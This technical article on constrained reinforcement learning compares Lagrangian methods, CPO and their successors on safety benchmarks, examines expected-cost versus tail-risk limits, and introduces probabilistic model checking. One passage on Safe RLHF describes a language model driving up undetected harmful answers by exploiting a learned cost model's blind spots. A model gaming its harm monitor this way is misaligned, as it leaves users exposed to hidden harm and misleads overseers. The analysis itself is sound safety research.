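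$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

and alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on this objective. The second adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which is the price of cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The price goes up while the policy is over the limit and down while it is under. The designer no longer has to find a fixed penalty by trial and error.

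At the robot's best feasible policy, the right penalty is about 71.6 per fall, so allowing one more percentage point of falls would increase the return by about 0.72. But with this penalty the two routes are equally attractive, so the penalty alone does not determine that the robot should choose $p = 0.388$.

Suppose the robot starts with a penalty of zero per fall and a learning rate of 100, and switches to the best route at each update. It takes the short route for the first 24 updates, because each one raises the penalty by only 3. Once the penalty passes 71.6, the robot switches to the long route, and the penalty falls by 1.9 per update until the short route is better again. From then on it alternates between the two. In the long run it takes the short route, which has a fall rate of 5%, on 38.8% of updates. Its average fall rate is exactly 2%, but no single policy it uses is close to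 the optimal one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) states more generally that standard primal-dual methods usually guarantee convergence only on average, and that the latest policy may never converge.

Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes these jumps smaller but does not remove their cause. *SGPC* (2026) explains that the multiplier falls while the policy is within the limit, so the reward then dominates and the policy may exceed the limit again. Solving for the multiplier exactly would not help. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above.

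Yu and colleagues add a quadratic term to the multiplier's objective so that the multiplier responds smoothly. They also give extra weight to the costs of high-return episodes, so that the multiplier can start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit. Another remedy is PID control, a method from engineering. The standard update adds up past violations. PID control adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing.

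Achiam and colleagues stress that only at convergence does a primal-dual method guarantee that the policy meets its constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting, but it notes that CPO is more complex to implement than a Lagrangian version of PPO. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on violations for their method, but the bound applies to the point where the policy and the multiplier stop changing, in problems with a finite number of states.

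The Lagrangian method also has to raise its penalty whenever the agent finds a more rewarding way to break the limit. If the reward for a delivery by the short route rises from 10 to 16, the right penalty per fall rises from 71.6 to about 188. If the penalty rises by 3 per update, the Lagrangian robot would take the short route for about 39 updates before the penalty was high enough. CPO calculates $\nu$ from scratch at every update, so with accurate gradients it would reach the new penalty immediately and keep $p$ at 0.388.

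## How closely are cost limits kept in experiments?

At CPO's usual settings, Proposition 2 allows costs far above any limit an engineer would choose. In simulation, however, CPO's final policies usually have costs near the limit, though many exceed it. A policy that ends within the limit may also have exceeded it many times during training.

### CPO's own tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running round a circle with a radius of 10 or 15, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step more than 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre line. No wall keeps it within this strip. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They used three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, which they tested only in Circle. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2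 in Gather.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with TRPO without a cost limit, TRPO with a fixed penalty on cost, and a primal-dual method that took the same kind of trust-region step as CPO. The paper's curves average five runs for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

TRPO, trained without a limit, settled on behaviour that broke the limits, which confirms that the limits restricted what the agents could do. CPO brought the average cost to the limit almost exactly with the point mass and approximately with the other robots. The primal-dual method usually finished within the limit but exceeded it at times during training. With the ant in Circle, the method appeared safe until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the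 return.

Fixed penalties were hard to set. In the Circle task, the ant incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

Only the point-mass Gather curves show the true cost. The others show the shaped cost, which includes a safety margin, so they show that CPO can keep a quantity near a limit, but not how many violations occurred. In a separate comparison of true costs, Achiam and colleagues found that shaping almost completely compensated for CPO's errors. Without shaping, CPO came close to satisfying the limit. Part of CPO's safety in these tests therefore came from a margin that is not part of its theorem.

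The result also depended on tuning. One setting controls how much weight the estimates of cost advantages give to distant steps. When this setting was at its highest value, the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a better value by trying three. Such a search is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would have caused violations of the cost limit.

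### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a more demanding set of simulated tasks. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazardous areas, fragile vases and other obstacles. The main benchmark has 18 environments, and the layout varies so that the robot can't memorise a safe path. Achiam writes in his thesis that Safety Gym "allows us to find the limits of CPO" and inspired work in a different direction. That work returned to Lagrangian methods and added PID control.

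*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. It also compared three code libraries: OpenAI's original, RL-Safety-Algorithms, and the paper's own, SafePO. All runs used a cost limit of 25. The table gives final costs as multiples of that limit, so values above 1 are violations.

| Task | CPO (OpenAI) | CPO (RL-Safety-Algorithms) | CPO (SafePO) | Lagrangian TRPO (OpenAI) |
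|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.04 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.10 | 0.94 |

In experiments with OpenAI's code, CPO's costs were between two and nearly four times the limit. Lagrangian TRPO's costs were close to the limit or below it, and Lagrangian PPO's were below it on all four tasks. CPO achieved more reward than either, largely because it exceeded the limit.

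CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks with all three libraries, so a fault in one library's code can't explain the violations. The size of the excess depended on the library. On PointGoal1, CPO exceeded the limit by about 100% with two libraries and by 10% with the third.

### Why policies exceed their limits

An agent has to estimate its expected cost from a limited number of trials. Suppose the delivery robot is at $p = 0.388$, where its true fall rate is exactly the limit of 2%, and it makes 1,000 deliveries between updates. The standard error of the measured fall rate is

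$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.44 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the estimate is one standard error too low, CPO uses a fall rate of 1.56%, which appears to leave room under the limit for more risk. It then raises $p$ as far as the trust region allows, to 0.457, and the true fall rate becomes 2.34%. An estimate that is too high makes the next policy too cautious. Sampling error alone can therefore make the policy's fall rate oscillate around the limit.

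Rare costs make this problem worse. In the Ant-Gather task, each update used 100,000 steps, or about 200 full-length episodes, and the limit was 0.2 bombs per episode. An ant exactly at the limit would therefore collect about 40 bombs per update. If the collisions are independent, the standard error of that count is about six bombs, or 16% of the limit.

CPO's cost constraint also takes effect only near the limit, so it doesn't slow a policy's approach to the limit before then. The approximations CPO uses to compute each step add further errors and, according to Ji and colleagues, occasionally lead to inappropriate updates.

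A starting policy that already exceeds the limit causes violations even with perfect estimates. Suppose the delivery robot begins at $p = 0.9$, where its fall rate is 4.5%. With a KL limit of 0.01, the first update lowers $p$ only to 0.858. The robot gets within the cost limit on the ninth update, at $p = 0.388$, so the first nine policies, including the starting one, break the limit. A larger trust region would shorten the recovery but loosen the bound in Proposition 2.

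### Projection and PID control

Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes a TRPO step that ignores the cost, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies an approximate version of the cost limit. For the delivery robot, the TRPO step goes from 0.365 to 0.433, and the projection brings it back to 0.388. CPO reaches the same policy here because the robot's policy has only one parameter. With many parameters, the nearest safe policy is generally not the safe policy with the highest surrogate return.

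PID control keeps the Lagrangian method but changes how it sets the penalty $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta\right).$$

Here $e$ is the current excess over the limit, $\sum e$ is the running total of past excesses, and $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost. The designer chooses the three coefficients. The ordinary Lagrangian update has only the middle term, with $K_I$ as its learning rate. With that update and a learning rate of 100, the delivery robot's penalty took 24 updates to become high enough. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 2{,}000$ raises the penalty by 60 as soon as the fall rate reaches 5%, and the robot switches to the long route after four updates. It still alternates between the routes afterwards, because it always switches to whichever is currently better.

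In Achiam's thesis, the proportional term damped oscillations in cost and return on a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot. The derivative term $K_D \Delta$ could prevent costs from overshooting the limit.

Ji and colleagues tested these methods on 20 navigation tasks. Their results average out as follows, with costs as multiples of the limit and rewards as multiples of what PPO earned without a limit:

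| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 20 of 20 | 7.89 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 11 of 20 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 12 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 6 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| PPO with PID control | 11 of 20 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Every constrained method removed most of the cost, but none stayed within the limit on every task. Lagrangian PPO came closest, but its reward was about half of CPO's. PCPO's average cost was about a tenth lower than CPO's, and its average reward was about two fifths lower.

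In these tests, PID control did not reduce the average final cost of Lagrangian PPO, but Ji and colleagues found that it produced policies far above the cost limit less often during training. They also found that Lagrangian PPO swung between very safe and very unsafe policies more than CPO did, so a run can be unstable even when its final average cost is good.

All these methods kept to the cost limit better on six velocity tasks, in which a simulated body learns to move forwards without going too fast, than on the navigation tasks. CPO, PCPO and PID control stayed within the limit on all six. Lagrangian PPO exceeded it on one and Lagrangian TRPO on two, including a humanoid task where its cost was 2.38 times the limit. Ji and colleagues link the stronger oscillation on navigation tasks to the greater randomness of those tasks, which also makes costs harder to estimate.

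### Violations during training

The final cost says little about what happened on the way to it. Milosevic and colleagues therefore add up the excesses over the whole of training and call the total the cost regret:

$$\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\right).$$

Policies under the limit add nothing to this sum, so a very safe policy cannot cancel out an unsafe one. The Lagrangian delivery robot averages a fall rate of exactly 2% in the long run, but it takes the short route on 38.8% of updates and exceeds the limit by 0.03 each time, so its regret after 1,000 updates is about 11.6.

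Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, whose trust region shrinks near the cost limit, with nine other methods. They used four navigation and four locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs of 10 million steps each. C-TRPO had lower regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks. The largest proportional reduction was on a locomotion task, where regret fell from 1,142 to 105, or about 91%.

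C-TRPO also changes how the policy recovers from a violation. CPO returns to maximising reward as soon as it can reach a safe policy, so a small error can take it over the limit again. C-TRPO continues to reduce the cost until it falls to 80% of the limit. To test whether this rule alone explained the improvement, Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO. C-TRPO without the rule still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the reshaped trust region itself contributed to the improvement.

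Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO's final policies as probably safe and CPO's as probably unsafe, based on costs pooled across tasks. Pooling lets a safe task offset an unsafe one. C-TRPO's final costs exceeded the benchmark's usual limit of 25 on three of the eight tasks, at 27.1, 29.6 and 36.8, while CPO's exceeded it on five. When they added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on one task, its regret rose.

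P3O, a method that adds a penalty for costs over the limit, had lower regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. On the navigation tasks, it was often too cautious to be useful. In one, it earned a reward of 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO.

### The 2026 results

*CSPO* introduces a Lagrangian method that adjusts its response to a violation according to how quickly the cost changes with the policy. Let $g$ be the current excess over the limit and $\nabla g$ its gradient. To a first approximation, the shortest change in the policy's parameters that returns it to the limit has length

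$$\frac{g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the delivery robot's fall rate is 0.0055 above its limit and rises by 0.049 per unit of $p$. The robot therefore has to reduce $p$ by 0.0055/0.049, or about 0.112, to 0.388.

CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess at a time, because its estimates are noisy. It does this by temporarily raising the penalty from $\lambda$ to about

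$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

while the policy is over the limit. The extra penalty is smaller where the cost changes steeply, since a strong correction there could overshoot. It disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so it does not change the best feasible policy.

The CSPO paper compares its method with 11 others on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. The table shows final costs on the four navigation tasks, with rewards in brackets.

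| Task | CSPO | Lagrangian PPO | PID control | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 23.4 (0.7) | 25.8 (0.5) | 32.7 (−1.4) | 33.3 (0.9) | 34.8 (0.7) |
| CarGoal | 24.0 (27.1) | 26.8 (27.7) | 24.6 (6.2) | 27.4 (26.7) | 28.3 (23.1) |
| PointButton | 24.4 (10.2) | 24.1 (9.1) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (7.0) | 28.9 (6.5) |
| PointGoal | 23.7 (23.8) | 22.0 (21.8) | 25.1 (6.4) | 26.9 (22.6) | 24.8 (19.3) |

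CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. In the table, CPO exceeded the limit by at most 8.3, which is a third of the limit. The bound of about 1,400 calculated earlier is far too loose to predict this result, although the numbers are not directly comparable because Proposition 2 limits the discounted cost. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, which agrees with the task-by-task figures from Milosevic and colleagues.

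On the Ant velocity task, PCPO's final cost was 18.5 and CPO's was 19.6, but PCPO's reward was only 1,729, compared with 3,056 for CPO. PCPO's projection cut the reward by nearly half while only slightly lowering a cost that was already acceptable.

On HalfCheetah, another velocity task, CSPO earned less reward (2,008) than an older method called FOCOPS (2,871), which also stayed within the cost limit. CSPO's results used an $\alpha$ chosen separately for each kind of task, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A version that sets $\alpha$ automatically kept costs similarly close to the limit but did not consistently earn more reward.

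On PointGoal, CSPO and Lagrangian PPO both finished below the cost limit, but during training CSPO violated it an average of 66 times per run and Lagrangian PPO 112 times. CSPO took an average of 3.1 training epochs to recover, and Lagrangian PPO took 7.1. Among the six methods compared, which did not include CPO or C-TRPO, CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and had the fewest violations on five.

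In the same measurements, PID control recovered from violations faster than Lagrangian PPO on seven of the nine tasks but had fewer violations on only two. It is therefore a better choice for limiting how long each violation lasts than for limiting how many occur.

Scores for the same method also differ between benchmarks. On PointGoal, Lagrangian PPO had a final cost of 1.5 times the limit in the 2023 tests and 0.88 times in the 2026 tests. On CarButton, PID control had a final cost of 0.40 times the limit in 2023 and 1.31 times in 2026. The two sets of tests used different code libraries and settings, so a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence of how a method will perform in a new implementation.

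### Learned costs in language models

Developers also use constrained reinforcement learning to make language models less harmful. Ji and colleagues cite Safe RLHF (2023) as one of the studies in which such methods made models less toxic. Safe RLHF uses human judgements to train a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to give helpful answers while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

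In Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator calculates the cost exactly. A cost model can be wrong, and this adds a term to any guarantee. Let $C$ be the true harm of an answer and $\hat{C}$ the cost model's score. If the average score is at most $d$, then

$$J_C(\pi) \le d + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[C - \hat{C}\right].$$

The last term is the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm. It depends on the newly trained policy's answers, which may differ from those that people judged to train the cost model.

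Suppose 2% of a language model's answers are harmful at first, and the cost model detects 95% of them. Detected harmful answers then make up 1.9% of all answers, and undetected ones 0.1%. The developer sets a limit of 1%. Training reduces detected harmful answers to 1% of all answers but raises undetected ones to 3%, because those receive a high reward and no penalty. The measured rate of harmful answers is now 1%, but the true rate is 4%. The unchanged cost model now detects only a quarter of the harmful answers.

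The delivery robot's faulty sensor has the same effect. If it misses half of all falls, a measured fall rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%.

Later work addresses other weaknesses. To deal with sampling error, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a model on separate data before accepting it. If the test uses scores from a learned cost model, its confidence level applies to those scores and not to actual harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation of Lagrangian methods, but training can still converge to a policy that exploits the cost model's errors. To bound actual harm, developers would also need to bound the cost model's error on the final policy's answers, for example by collecting new human judgements of a random sample of them.

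## What does a limit on expected cost leave out?

The cost limit of 25 in the Safety-Gymnasium tests applies to an average over episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that incurs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others. The second agent occasionally spends 250 steps in a hazardous area, but its average cost is the same as the first agent's.

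A limit on average cost constrains single episodes only loosely. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality at most $1/k$ of episodes can cost $k$ times the average or more. A limit of 25 therefore allows a cost of 250 or more in up to 10% of episodes. A high-confidence guarantee about the average leaves the same gap. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps every policy it runs within an expected-cost limit with high probability. That probability covers the randomness of learning, and a single episode can still exceed the limit.

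*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in a simulated double pendulum, where the motion is deterministic but the starting position varies. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the cost limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and favouring task performance from others. Some episodes resembled those of TRPO trained without a limit.

### When expected cost equals the probability of failure

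For the delivery robot, expected cost equals the probability of a fall. The same holds in any task where a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and later costs are not discounted.

If the episode continues after a failure, the total counts every unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected count is never lower than the probability of at least one failure:

$$P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of unsafe steps}\right].$$

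An engineer can therefore limit the probability of failure by limiting the expected count of unsafe steps, but this limit may be much too strict. For example, an agent that spends 50 steps in an unsafe area in 1% of episodes has a failure probability of 1% but an expected count of 0.5.

Discounting causes an error in the opposite, more dangerous direction. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 300 counts as $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so a policy that fails at step 300 in every episode satisfies an expected cost limit of 0.05.

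The discounted cost is still a probability, but of a different event. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discount as a $1-\gamma$ chance that the episode ends at each step, so the discounted value is the probability that no violation happens before the end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average. A robot with a 0.1% risk of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, but its expected discounted cost is 0.09.

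Researchers keep the discount because it makes learning easier. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the undiscounted equation for safety values does not induce a contraction, which would make repeated updates converge to a single solution. The discounted equation does, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed discount and applies a compensation factor to its probability estimates.

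If the length of an episode is known, the designer can also correct the limit by hand. A failure within $H$ steps has a weight of at least $\gamma^H$, so

$$P(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) \le \frac{J_C(\pi)}{\gamma^H}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing at most a 2% probability of failure within 300 steps requires a limit of about 0.001 on expected discounted cost. Model checking doesn't require this correction for discounting, because it can directly bound the probability of failure within a stated number of steps.

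### A limit on each decision

When the delivery robot's average risk of a fall is limited to 2%, its best policy takes the short route on 38.8% of deliveries, and each of those trips has a 5% risk of a fall.

A 2% limit on each decision rules out the short route altogether. The agent must always take the long route, which lowers the expected return from 7.35 to 5.994, a drop of nearly a fifth.

The choice between these two limits depends on who bears the risk. If a fall damages only the robot, the average is the relevant measure, because the owner pays for damage across all deliveries. If the robot can fall on a pedestrian, everyone who meets it on the short route faces the 5% risk, however safe its deliveries are elsewhere.

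### Stronger constraints and how they relate

Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode and $c_t$ the cost of step $t$. The main alternatives to a limit on expected cost are:

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \ell$ |
| Chance constraint | $P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C) \le \ell$ |
| Per-state limit, in expectation | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le w$ at every step |
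| Almost-sure limit on the episode | $P(C \le \ell) = 1$ |
| Almost-sure limit on each step | $P(c_t \le w) = 1$ at every step |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C) = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, C-\eta)\right]\right).$$

A chance constraint limits how often an episode's cost exceeds $\ell$, but not by how much. The agent that incurs a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten satisfies a chance constraint with $\ell = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, because exactly 10% of its episodes cost more than 25. Its CVaR at 10% is 250, which is ten times the corresponding CVaR limit of 25.

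A CVaR limit implies both the chance constraint and the expected-cost limit with the same $\ell$, since the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes. A chance constraint implies neither a CVaR limit nor an expected-cost limit. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 10,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise satisfies every chance constraint at 2%, but its expected cost is 100. An almost-sure limit on the episode's cost implies all three.

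A fixed limit $w$ on each step also limits the total, to $w$ times the number of steps if there is no discounting. A limit on the total doesn't impose the same fixed limit on each step, because an agent can use up its whole budget in one step. But Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total can be rewritten as a limit on each step whose threshold is the remaining budget. An agent that has used 20 of a budget of 25, for example, may incur at most 5 in the next step. They therefore treat the per-step form with changing thresholds as the more general one.

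### From mean and variance to a tail probability

CPO can enforce a chance constraint if each episode is assigned a cost of 1 when its original total cost exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. This works badly when $\varepsilon$ is small, because few episodes carry any information. At a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two violations.

Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization, the method of Tangri and Calliess, estimates the mean and variance of the cost instead. Cantelli's inequality turns these into a bound on the tail. If $C$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then for any $\lambda > 0$

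$$P(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

Setting $\lambda = \ell - \mu$ gives a bound on the probability of reaching the limit. That bound is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \le \ell .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the average cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

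The margin is large because the bound must hold for every distribution, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. For the delivery robot, the bound is exact. At a fall rate of 2%, the robot's cost has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0196. With $\ell = 1$, the inequality gives 0.0196/(0.0196 + 0.98²) = 0.02, which is the true probability of a fall.

To control the variance, the method also needs the average of $C^2$. CPO's surrogate works only for sums of step-by-step costs, and the square of a total is not such a sum. Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding the cost so far, $y_t$, to the state. Without discounting,

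$$C^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\right).$$

For example, if the first step costs 1 and the second costs 2, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 4 + 4 = 8. These add up to 9, the square of the total cost of 3. Each term now depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so the method can estimate cost advantages in the usual way.

The rest follows CPO. Each update maximises the surrogate return within a KL limit, subject to surrogate versions of two constraints:

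$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell-\mu)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu \le \ell .$$

The first is the Cantelli condition in squared form. The second is needed because a mean far above the limit would also satisfy the first.

### What the theorem and the experiments show

A policy that satisfies both constraints also satisfies the chance constraint. But as in CPO, each update satisfies only surrogate versions of the two constraints, and Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far it can violate the actual ones. The bound contains the same factor as Proposition 2, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the Cantelli constraint, that factor multiplies terms that grow as $1/\varepsilon$, so the bound is even looser for strict limits. The bound also requires a cost discount factor below 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, so it does not limit the violations in them.

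Tangri and Calliess tested the method with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on three simulated tasks, with 30 runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forwards on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table shows the share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit in the second half of training, with rewards in brackets.

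| Task | Cantelli method | CPO with a chance constraint | CPO with a CVaR limit | PPO without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% (81) | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 69.4% (1,321) |
| PointGoal | 1.1% (4.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 51.2% (69.0) |
| IcyLake | 1.6% (0.67) | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 30.8% (1.00) |

The Cantelli method stayed within the 2% limit in 82 of its 90 runs. CPO with a chance constraint did so in only two runs, both on IcyLake. On PointGoal, the CVaR version matched the Cantelli method, with 26 of 30 runs within the limit, and earned more reward, but it exceeded the limit in every EcoAnt run.

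The extra safety greatly reduced reward. On EcoAnt, the Cantelli method exceeded the cost limit a tenth as often as allowed, and it received 40% of CPO's reward. CPO's violation rate was only one percentage point above the allowed rate.

Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal settled outside the Cantelli condition, so meeting that condition does not explain the safe results on these two tasks. In the median run, the average cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rate is at most 2.6% on EcoAnt and 3.8% on PointGoal. The actual rates were lower because the bound is loose for these cost distributions.

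Assuming a normal distribution would have produced a far larger error. It predicts a violation rate of roughly one in a billion on EcoAnt, where the observed rate was about two million times higher, and one in ten million on PointGoal, where the observed rate was about 30,000 times higher.

The method's main statistical advantage also depends on the kind of cost. Tangri and Calliess prove, under several regularity assumptions, that its estimates stay reliable as $\varepsilon$ shrinks if most episodes incur some cost, as they do when the cost is battery use. When the cost comes from rare accidents, most episodes incur none, and the mean and variance are as hard to estimate as the accident rate.

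### Limits on the worst step and on every episode

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the expected value of the highest cost of any step in an episode. Its method, State-wise CPO, adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only the amount by which each new step's cost exceeds it. These amounts add up to the episode's highest cost, so a trust-region bound like CPO's applies to its expected value. Unlike CPO, the theoretical update keeps the penalty for policy change inside the constraint, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected highest cost then stays within the limit. In simulated robot tasks with a limit of zero, State-wise CPO brought costs close to zero, while CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian TRPO did not. The limit still applies to an average. If the highest cost is 1 in 2% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its expected value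 is only 0.02. The follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds a multiple of the variance to the constrained quantity, which gives a high-probability bound on the highest cost by the same reasoning as Cantelli's inequality.

Sauté RL aims to limit the total cost of an episode almost surely. An ordinary policy does not track the cost already incurred in an episode, so Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. Once the budget is spent, a large penalty $n$ replaces the normal reward at every step. They prove that with an infinite penalty the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided some policy can. In practice the penalty must be finite, and the guarantee is then only approximate. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at values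 of 10,000 and above, probably because of numerical errors. In a simpler pendulum task no test episode exceeded the budget, while a few did in Safety Gym. Each policy had 100 test episodes, and even zero violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a violation rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. The method does not address violations during training.

### When an average is the right limit

Expected costs are popular partly because they are convenient. Wachi and colleagues point out that expected costs have the same structure as expected returns, since the expected value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their expected values. An algorithm can therefore reuse its value networks and gradients for costs, and Lagrangian methods follow directly. Variances and tail averages require additions to the algorithm, such as the enlarged state in the Cantelli method.

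For some costs, the average is what the operator cares about. Suppose the cost is wear on a motor. The agent that incurs 25 in every episode accumulates 25,000 over 1,000 episodes. The agent that incurs 250 in a tenth of its episodes has the same expected total, with a standard deviation of about 2,400, so a maintenance budget would be much the same for both. The same applies to energy or money spent over many episodes, as long as no single episode can exhaust the supply.

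Stricter constraints may also leave few policies or none to choose from. An almost-sure ban on falls would keep the delivery robot in the depot. The Cantelli condition can exclude every policy even when some satisfy the chance constraint. In State-wise CPO, Zhao and colleagues settled for a limit in expectation because, without prior knowledge of the environment, no method can guarantee that every training step is safe.

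## What does a model checker prove about a policy?

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an event, such as a fall within 50 deliveries, from a complete model of the environment. The model must include every transition probability, which TRPO and CPO can learn without, but the result contains no sampling error.

Probabilistic model checking dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms work correctly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes later uses in airbags, pacemakers and satellites, where engineers need to know how likely a dangerous failure is.

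### The inputs and the induced Markov chain

To check a policy, a model checker needs four inputs:

- a finite MDP, with the probability of every transition;
- labels that mark which states count as, for example, "fallen" or "delivered";
- the policy;
- a property, which is a precise statement about the labels, such as "the probability of reaching a fallen state within 50 steps is at most 0.1".

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists three possible results: the property holds, the property fails, or the program runs out of time or memory. The reward used to train the policy affects the result only if the property refers to it.

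A policy settles every choice in the MDP. This leaves a purely random process, the induced Markov chain, which moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

For the delivery robot at $p = 0.388$, this sum gives the fall rate of 2% per delivery. The chain needs only two states to count falls, "no fall yet" and "fallen". On each delivery, the robot moves from the first to the second with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays in the first.

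*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) builds the chain outwards from the starting state and adds only states that the policy can reach. The method includes every action to which the policy gives a positive probability. At $p = 0.388$ the robot is more likely to take the long route, so checking only the policy's most likely action would leave out the short route and give a 4.9% chance of a fall in 50 deliveries, instead of the real policy's 64%.

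The formula assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If the robot takes the short route only on its first delivery of the day, the state must also record whether that delivery has happened.

### Reading PCTL formulas

Engineers usually write properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Three formulas show the main types of property. Two are about a robot on a small grid and come from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021). The third comes from *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017).

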